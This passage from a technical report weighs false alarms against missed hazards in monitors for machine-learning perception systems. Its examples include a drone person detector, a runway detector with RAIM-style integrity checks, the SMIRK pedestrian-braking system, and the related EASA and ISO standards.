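Under the cost rule, each accuracy limit implies how much more harmful a misread sign is than slowing down needlessly. Suppose slowing down would prevent all the harm from a misread sign. At 70% accuracy, slowing down helps in 30% of cases and is needless in 70%, so it breaks even if a misread sign is 70/30, or about 2.3, times as harmful as slowing down needlessly. If a misread sign were 1,000 times as harmful, the car should slow down whenever accuracy was below 99.9%. The classifier doesn't reach that even on clean images, so the car would always drive slowly. In practice, a single misreading in a stream of images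 may do no harm, which makes a lower limit more reasonable.

### What a threshold report should contain

Whoever approves a monitor needs enough information to check the choice of threshold and revise it when conditions change. The table shows the main contents of a threshold report, with invented entries for a runway monitor.

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule and budget | At most 5% of ordinary flights with a false alarm, fixed before testing |
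| False alarm rate at new sites | 3 of 60 flights, each to a different new airport: 5% (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 13.9%) |
| Detection rate, faulty exposure control | 57 of 60 flights: 95% (86.1% to 99.0%) |
| Detection rate, dirty lens | 30 of 60 flights: 50% (36.8% to 63.2%) |
| Assumed hazard rate | 1 in 1,000 flights, plausibly between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 |
| Assumed costs | A miss costs 1,000 false alarms |

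The team should fix its procedure for choosing the threshold before it sees the test results, or it may pick one that suits only the test data. In *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (2026), a paper on software for public defibrillators, the researchers set the threshold on validation data to reach a required specificity (one minus the false alarm rate). They then applied it unchanged to the test patients, although it lowered the detection rate somewhat.

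The false alarm rate should be measured at new sites because it may differ from the target there. One of the robot monitors that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested had a target rate of 5% but averaged 26.5% on tasks left out of its training.

The interval should suit small samples. Monitizer uses the textbook formula

*p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*),

where *p̂* is the measured rate and *n* the number of inputs. If none of the 60 flights had a false alarm, this would give an interval of exactly zero, although the true rate could be almost 5%. The intervals in the table come from the binomial distribution and don't have this problem. They count flights instead of images, because images from one flight are not independent.

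Detection rates for each type of drift are more useful than an average across types. The average for the two types in the table is 72.5%, which hides that the monitor misses half of all dirty lenses.

Stating the hazard rate and costs lets a reader check whether the monitor is worth using. For faulty exposure control, the monitor is better than having no monitor if hazards occur on more than about 1 in 19,000 flights. At the least favourable ends of both intervals, that threshold rises to about 1 in 6,200. For dirty lenses, the two thresholds are 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 2,600. The monitor is therefore worth using at the assumed rate of 1 in 1,000, but if the true rate is closer to 1 in 10,000, 60 test flights are too few to tell whether it is.

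## How can system design make false alarms rarer or less costly?

Even a monitor with a well-chosen threshold raises some false alarms. The rest of the system can filter out the shortest ones and respond more mildly to the others, or it can base its alarms on better evidence than an unusual score.

### Waiting for several flagged frames

A persistence rule raises an alarm only after the monitor has flagged several frames in a row. If a monitor flags 5% of ordinary frames and the flags are independent, the chance that it flags all three frames in a given run of three is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But an odd scene often lasts for seconds, so after one frame is flagged, the next is more likely to be flagged too.

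The table shows how much burst length matters for a camera that takes 10 frames a second. In every row, the monitor flags 5% of ordinary frames, and each burst counts as one alarm.

| Chance that the frame after a flagged one is also flagged | Average burst | False alarms per hour, no rule | False alarms per hour, three-frame rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 1 frame | 1,710 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 frames | 900 | 225 |
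| 90% | 10 frames | 180 | 146 |
| 97% | 30 frames | 60 | 56 |

The rule almost eliminates false alarms caused by momentary noise, but it barely reduces those caused by glare that lasts three seconds. To cut the 60 alarms in the last row to 6, the monitor would have to wait for about 69 consecutive flagged frames, which takes seven seconds. Engineers should therefore use recordings of ordinary operation to measure a persistence rule's effect, rather than calculate it from the rate per frame.

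Waiting also delays justified alarms. Suppose the monitor flags 60% of foggy frames, independently of one another. Without the three-frame rule, it raises an alarm after an average of 1.7 frames. With the rule, the average is 9.1 frames. A car at 20 metres per second travels about 15 metres in the extra three-quarters of a second. If the fog lasts only one second, the monitor raises no alarm 30% of the time under the rule.

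A looser rule, such as three flagged frames out of the last five, is a compromise. If frames are independent and 5% of ordinary frames are flagged, about 1 ordinary frame in 860 would meet this rule. Once fog had lasted five frames, 68% of frames would meet it, compared with 22% for a rule requiring three flagged frames in a row.

### Separate thresholds for raising and clearing an alarm

A score that hovers around the threshold can switch an alarm on and off repeatedly. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the scores of eight consecutive frames are 9.0, 10.2, 9.7, 10.1, 9.6, 10.3, 9.5 and 7.8. The monitor raises three alarms in less than a second. If it instead clears an alarm only when the score falls below 8, it raises one alarm, which lasts from the second frame to the seventh.

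Engineers call this arrangement hysteresis. It reduces the number of interruptions but not the chance of at least one. It also keeps the model out of use for longer, here for six frames instead of three. This is usually worthwhile when each switch is disruptive. Torens and colleagues, who built the drone monitor that the runway study later reused, warn of "chattering", or frequent switching between a network and its backup.

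They also ask whether a system should ever switch back to the network after an alarm. If it never does, a single false alarm ends the function for the rest of the flight. In the earlier example of a two-minute approach with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per frame, the function would be lost on 70% of ordinary approaches if the frames were independent.

### Responding in proportion

A system can match its response to how unusual an image is. It can log a slightly unusual image for later review, warn the operator about a stranger one, restrict its own actions, and stop using the model only as a last resort. Logging an image does almost no harm, so it can have a much lower threshold than an emergency stop. The table gives invented thresholds for the same camera.

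| Response | Share of ordinary frames above the threshold | Frames per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Log the image | 5% | 1,800 |
| Warn the operator | 0.1% | 36 |
| Restrict the system, for example to a lower speed | 0.001% | 0.36 |
| Stop using the model | 1 in 36 million | 0.001 |

The lower two rows are hard to achieve by raising the threshold alone, because nobody has enough independent ordinary data to calibrate thresholds that high. A higher score also doesn't always mean greater danger, as the runway monitor's results in fog showed. It would be safer to base the stronger responses on additional evidence, such as an alarm that persists or a second sensor that disagrees with the camera.

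In the design by Torens and colleagues, a warning light comes on when the monitor filters out an image. A counter shows how many images the monitor has filtered out in total and in the last 30 seconds, and the pilot can decide whether to abort the flight. The pilot also always sees the camera picture and can look for people on the landing site without the network's help.

The counter is a sensible way to present frequent alarms, but pilots need to know what it normally shows. The network processes up to 15 frames a second, or 450 in 30 seconds. If the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of them, the counter would normally show about 22, and a pilot who didn't know this might abort a safe flight.

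Torens and colleagues also suggest warning levels that trigger before the system leaves its operational design domain (ODD). For example, a drone with a ceiling of 50 metres could warn its pilot at 45 metres. This gives the pilot time to correct the problem, though it adds warnings about flights that would never have crossed the limit.

### Fallbacks that keep the system working

The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on what the system can do afterwards. The German drone represented an air taxi that must not land if people are on the landing site. If the network wrongly detects a person, the aircraft can hover and look again, fly to another site, or ask a remote pilot for help. An airliner can't hover, so the same error is much more disruptive on a runway approach.

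Even a mild fallback can become unavailable, because an air taxi has a limited battery and alternative landing sites can fill up. Torens and colleagues warn that a high rate of false alarms, or many at once in different places, could have the same effect as a denial-of-service attack. A safety analysis that covers only one false alarm at a time would miss this, particularly if low sun triggered alarms in every aircraft over a city.

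The best fallback performs the same task nearly as well by other means, for example a conventional navigation system that takes over from a camera-based network. With a backup that good, the network may be unnecessary. If it is still worth having for a small gain in accuracy or range, false alarms matter little because each one loses only that gain.

### The case for "monitor and recover"

*Monitor and Recover* (Lin and Lee, 2025) criticizes most research on unfamiliar data for having the wrong aim. Many methods detect a change in the data so that the network can abstain from deciding. Lin and Lee argue that these methods are too conservative for real use because they flag changes the system could have handled. They also lead to inaction, which is especially undesirable when no person is there to take over.

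They propose two replacements. A monitor should predict violations of a safety property directly, as the car monitor that measured distance to obstacles did. When the data has changed, the system should try to repair the input instead of rejecting it. In their example, a learned controller applies a sequence of image operations, such as removing noise or evening out the contrast. It chooses operations that bring the data closer to a reference set, without consulting or retraining the classifier that will use the images.

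The earlier runway results support the complaint that OOD monitors are too conservative, since the monitor there rejected correct outputs at almost the same rate as incorrect ones. But predicting safety violations directly can still cause false alarms, as it did with the car monitor, and the system must be able to measure the safety property involved.

Brightening a dark image may reveal a pedestrian, but no repair can restore one that the sensor never recorded. A repaired image may also look ordinary enough to pass an OOD monitor even though the network still misinterprets it. Lin and Lee say their method only partially restores a classifier's performance.

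Whether partial recovery is good enough depends on the stakes. Let *e* be the share of repaired inputs on which the model is still wrong, *M* the harm from a wrong output and *C* the harm from using the fallback. If the fallback would prevent all the harm from wrong outputs, using the repaired input is better only when

*eM* < *C*.

If a wrong output is five times as harmful as the fallback, the model can be wrong on up to 20% of repaired inputs before repair does more harm than the fallback. If it is 1,000 times as harmful, the limit is 0.1%, which a partial repair is unlikely to meet. Recovery therefore looks most promising where mistakes do little harm or where there is no usable fallback. In other cases, the system could try a repair while it hovers or slows down, and resume only after an independent check.

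Lin and Lee are right that abstaining can be worse than acting, but they treat abstention as if it always meant doing nothing. A drone can also abstain by waiting three seconds and taking another 45 pictures.

### German flight tests

Another approach is to use the model only in conditions for which its designers prepared it, known as its operational design domain (ODD). Torens and colleagues tested this at an airport in Cochstedt, Germany, in October 2022. Their drone made 12 flights, 11 of them over mannequins, and recorded 6,993 images. The ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of normal. The team planned six of the flights outside these limits, for example at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees.

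They labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand and compared the detector's performance on all of them with its performance on those within the limits. Precision is the share of reported people who were really there, and recall is the share of people present that the detector found.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Within the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The improvement came from limits on height, speed and camera angle, not from the image-based OOD score. The drone can measure all three with other sensors, and a pilot can understand and check an alarm that reads "62 metres, limit 50" more easily than an OOD score.

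Torens and colleagues don't report how many images the limits removed, but the recall figures imply that the filter removed at least about 40% of the mannequins. If a share *w* of the mannequins appeared in images within the ODD, the detector found 0.87*w* of all the mannequins there. This can't exceed the 0.51 it found overall, so *w* is at most about 0.59. If the filter removed half the mannequins, the detector had found only about 15% of those, so the filter would have discarded few correct detections.

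A 40% loss would be far too high in service, but it mostly reflects a test plan that deliberately included bad conditions. A drone that stayed within its limits would lose much less. Even under approved conditions, the detector missed 13% of mannequins (a recall of 0.87), and no ODD check could catch those misses.

The team describes a similar trade-off for the image-based score without measuring it. A lower cutoff should improve the detector's results on the remaining images, but it leaves the aircraft without a detector more often. The monitors weren't connected to the autopilot, so the tests also couldn't show how repeated alarms would affect a landing.

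### A pedestrian-braking system called SMIRK

In some designs, a false alarm from the monitor can cause an accident. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for a simulated car. When the car's radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An autoencoder then checks whether the detected object resembles the pedestrians in the training data. The car doesn't brake for an object the autoencoder rejects, even if it is a real pedestrian.

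The team added this check to prevent "ghost braking", which they considered dangerous because a driver cannot counteract it. Unlike alarms from most monitors in this report, an alarm here stops the car from braking, so a false alarm on a real pedestrian turns a correct detection into a miss.

Borg and colleagues set the threshold at a reconstruction error of 0.004, roughly the value at which the number of rejected samples in the validation data equalled the number of true outliers. When these numbers are equal, there are as many false alarms as missed outliers, because each ordinary sample rejected is matched by an outlier accepted. This method weights the two errors equally, even if one has worse consequences.

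On a separate set of 208,884 verification images, the check rejected all the simple shapes, such as pyramids, that the network had mistaken for people. The table shows the effect on three of the system's requirements.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
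| Five-image sequences with at least two misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone exceeded the limit on false detections, and adding the autoencoder brought the system within it. But within 80 metres, the autoencoder removed only 307 false detections and raised the number of misses from 210 to 2,972. All the added misses were within 50 metres, where braking is most urgent. The safety case also gives two limits for the last row. The written requirement allows 1% of sequences to fail, while the results table allows 3%. The complete system meets only the 3% limit.

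On the team's internal test images, the check rejected 20 of 101,320 correctly detected pedestrians within 80 metres, or 0.02%. On the verification images it rejected 1.8%, a rate about 90 times as high. Only the verification images included children, but this doesn't explain most of the increase, since children account for just 203 of the added misses and men for 2,546. The false alarm rate for a given threshold can therefore vary widely between sets of simulated people.

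SMIRK also applies the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so an object that the check rejects once stays rejected. This is the opposite of a persistence rule. At 10 frames a second, a pedestrian four seconds from collision appears in about 40 frames, and a false alarm in any of them prevents braking. If each frame had an independent 1.8% chance of rejection, the check would reject about half of all pedestrians at least once. The real share is probably much lower because errors cluster on particular pedestrians, but the rate per image still understates the risk per encounter.

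The complete system did well in simulated drives. It began braking at once in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, although two ended in collisions because the pedestrian started so close. It never braked for the shapes in 13 other scenarios. Repeat runs with slightly altered speeds and positions also succeeded. However, 25 pedestrian scenarios and their variations are too few to rule out rejections in a few per cent of encounters.

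Two design choices reduced the autoencoder's errors. Borg and colleagues first gave it the whole image, but the background obscured the differences between objects, so they gave it only the area around each detection. They also turned the check off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it couldn't reliably tell pedestrians from cylinders. Turning off a monitor where it performs badly is reasonable if the team documents and tests the gap, as this team did.

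### Integrity monitoring from satellite navigation

Satellite navigation has an older solution to false alarms. A receiver needs signals from four satellites to work out its position and correct its clock. With five or more, it can check whether the signals agree. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) raises an alert if they disagree by more than their normal errors would explain. Its designers specify the probabilities of a false alert and of missing a dangerous error. If the satellites in view can't meet both requirements, the receiver reports that the check is unavailable.

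Valentin and colleagues adapted RAIM to the camera system that predicts a margin of error for each runway corner. It works as follows:

1. The network predicts the image coordinates of the four corners and a standard deviation for each coordinate.
2. The software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit these predictions.
3. It calculates where the corners should appear from there, divides each mismatch by its predicted standard deviation, and adds up the squares.
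4. It raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold, *T*.

Four corners give eight coordinates, and position and orientation have six unknowns. If the errors are Gaussian and the predicted standard deviations are right, the sum therefore follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom. The chance that it exceeds *T* is then e^(−*T*/2), so for a false alarm rate of α the threshold is

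*T* = −2 ln α.

(The algorithm as printed in the paper has the comparison the wrong way round and would reject the best fits, but the text describes it correctly.)

The formula gives both kinds of error. The table's third column is the size of mismatch, in standard deviations, that the test would detect 99.9% of the time. The last column is the false alarm rate if the true errors are 20% larger than the network predicts.

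| Intended false alarm rate | Threshold *T* | Mismatch detected 99.9% of the time | Actual rate if errors are 20% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.0 | 5.4 | 12.5% |
| 0.1% | 13.8 | 6.7 | 0.83% |
| 1 in 36 million | 34.8 | 8.9 | 1 in 177,000 |

Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 1 in 36 million raises the smallest reliably detectable mismatch by only about two-thirds. Few OOD monitors could make this trade, because their designers don't know how often ordinary inputs produce such extreme scores.

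The last column shows how much the false alarm rate depends on the network's margins of error. Valentin and colleagues found their network's margins slightly too small and suggest enlarging them by about 20% for safety-critical use. Without that correction, a monitor meant to give one false alarm per 1,000 hours at 10 frames a second would give one about every five hours. Valentin and colleagues warn that overly small margins could cause so many alerts that the system becomes unusable.

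To test detection, they took the network's predictions for 1,261 validation images and shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres, imitating a mistake the network sometimes makes. The sums for the unaltered predictions closely matched the theoretical distribution, and the sums for the altered predictions were clearly separate from them. The paper reports no measured false alarm or miss rate, and a 184-metre error is large, which probably makes it easier to detect.

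The method can also miss an error that affects all the corners together. If the network places every corner slightly too far to the left, the result may match a correct view from an aircraft pointing slightly to the right, and the sum then stays small. Shared errors are a greater concern here than in satellite navigation because one network predicts all four corners from one image, whereas each navigation signal comes from a different satellite. An independent source of position, such as a satellite receiver, could reveal some of these errors.

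### What the rules ask of monitors

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its current guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The agency asks developers to build systems that can monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD in both range and distribution, whether outputs stay within the expected performance, and whether the model's confidence is high enough. It also asks them to record the results. None of these objectives sets a maximum false alarm rate, so a monitor that rejected a fifth of ordinary images could in principle meet them.

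EASA's recording requirements may be more useful against false alarms than its monitoring requirements. EASA wants the recorded data to show when each deviation from expected behaviour happened, how severe it was, and how deviations develop over time. An airline could use these records to count needless alarms and correct the monitor's threshold. EASA presents the guidance as a first set of objectives, not as definitive or detailed guidance.

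Newer documents were still proposals in autumn 2026. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. The public comment period closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had not yet published its responses in September, and a second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

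EASA (2026) opened the next version of the guidance for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Handing control to a person on board would then no longer be a fallback, which makes the tolerable rate of false alarms more important. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested asking applicants how they detect drift and falling performance after deployment, but its list of questions doesn't include how often the detector may be wrong.

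Industry is writing a companion standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, on how to develop aircraft systems that use machine learning. The European standards body EUROCAE released a draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

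ASTM F3269-21, an existing standard for switching from a complex function to a safer backup, leaves the thresholds to its users. Torens and colleagues note that it has no requirements on when or how to switch. This is understandable, since a tolerable false alarm rate for a hovering drone would be wrong for an airliner, but a developer can therefore comply without stating a rate at all.

Car makers have similar freedom under ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as a camera system mistaking a shadow for a person. Developers must identify these hazards and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Borg and colleagues, who followed a draft of the standard, say it lets each organisation decide how to collect evidence and how to argue that the evidence is sufficient. They set their own numerical limits on false detections and missed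 pedestrians. The second limit prevented SMIRK from passing by rejecting every pedestrian.
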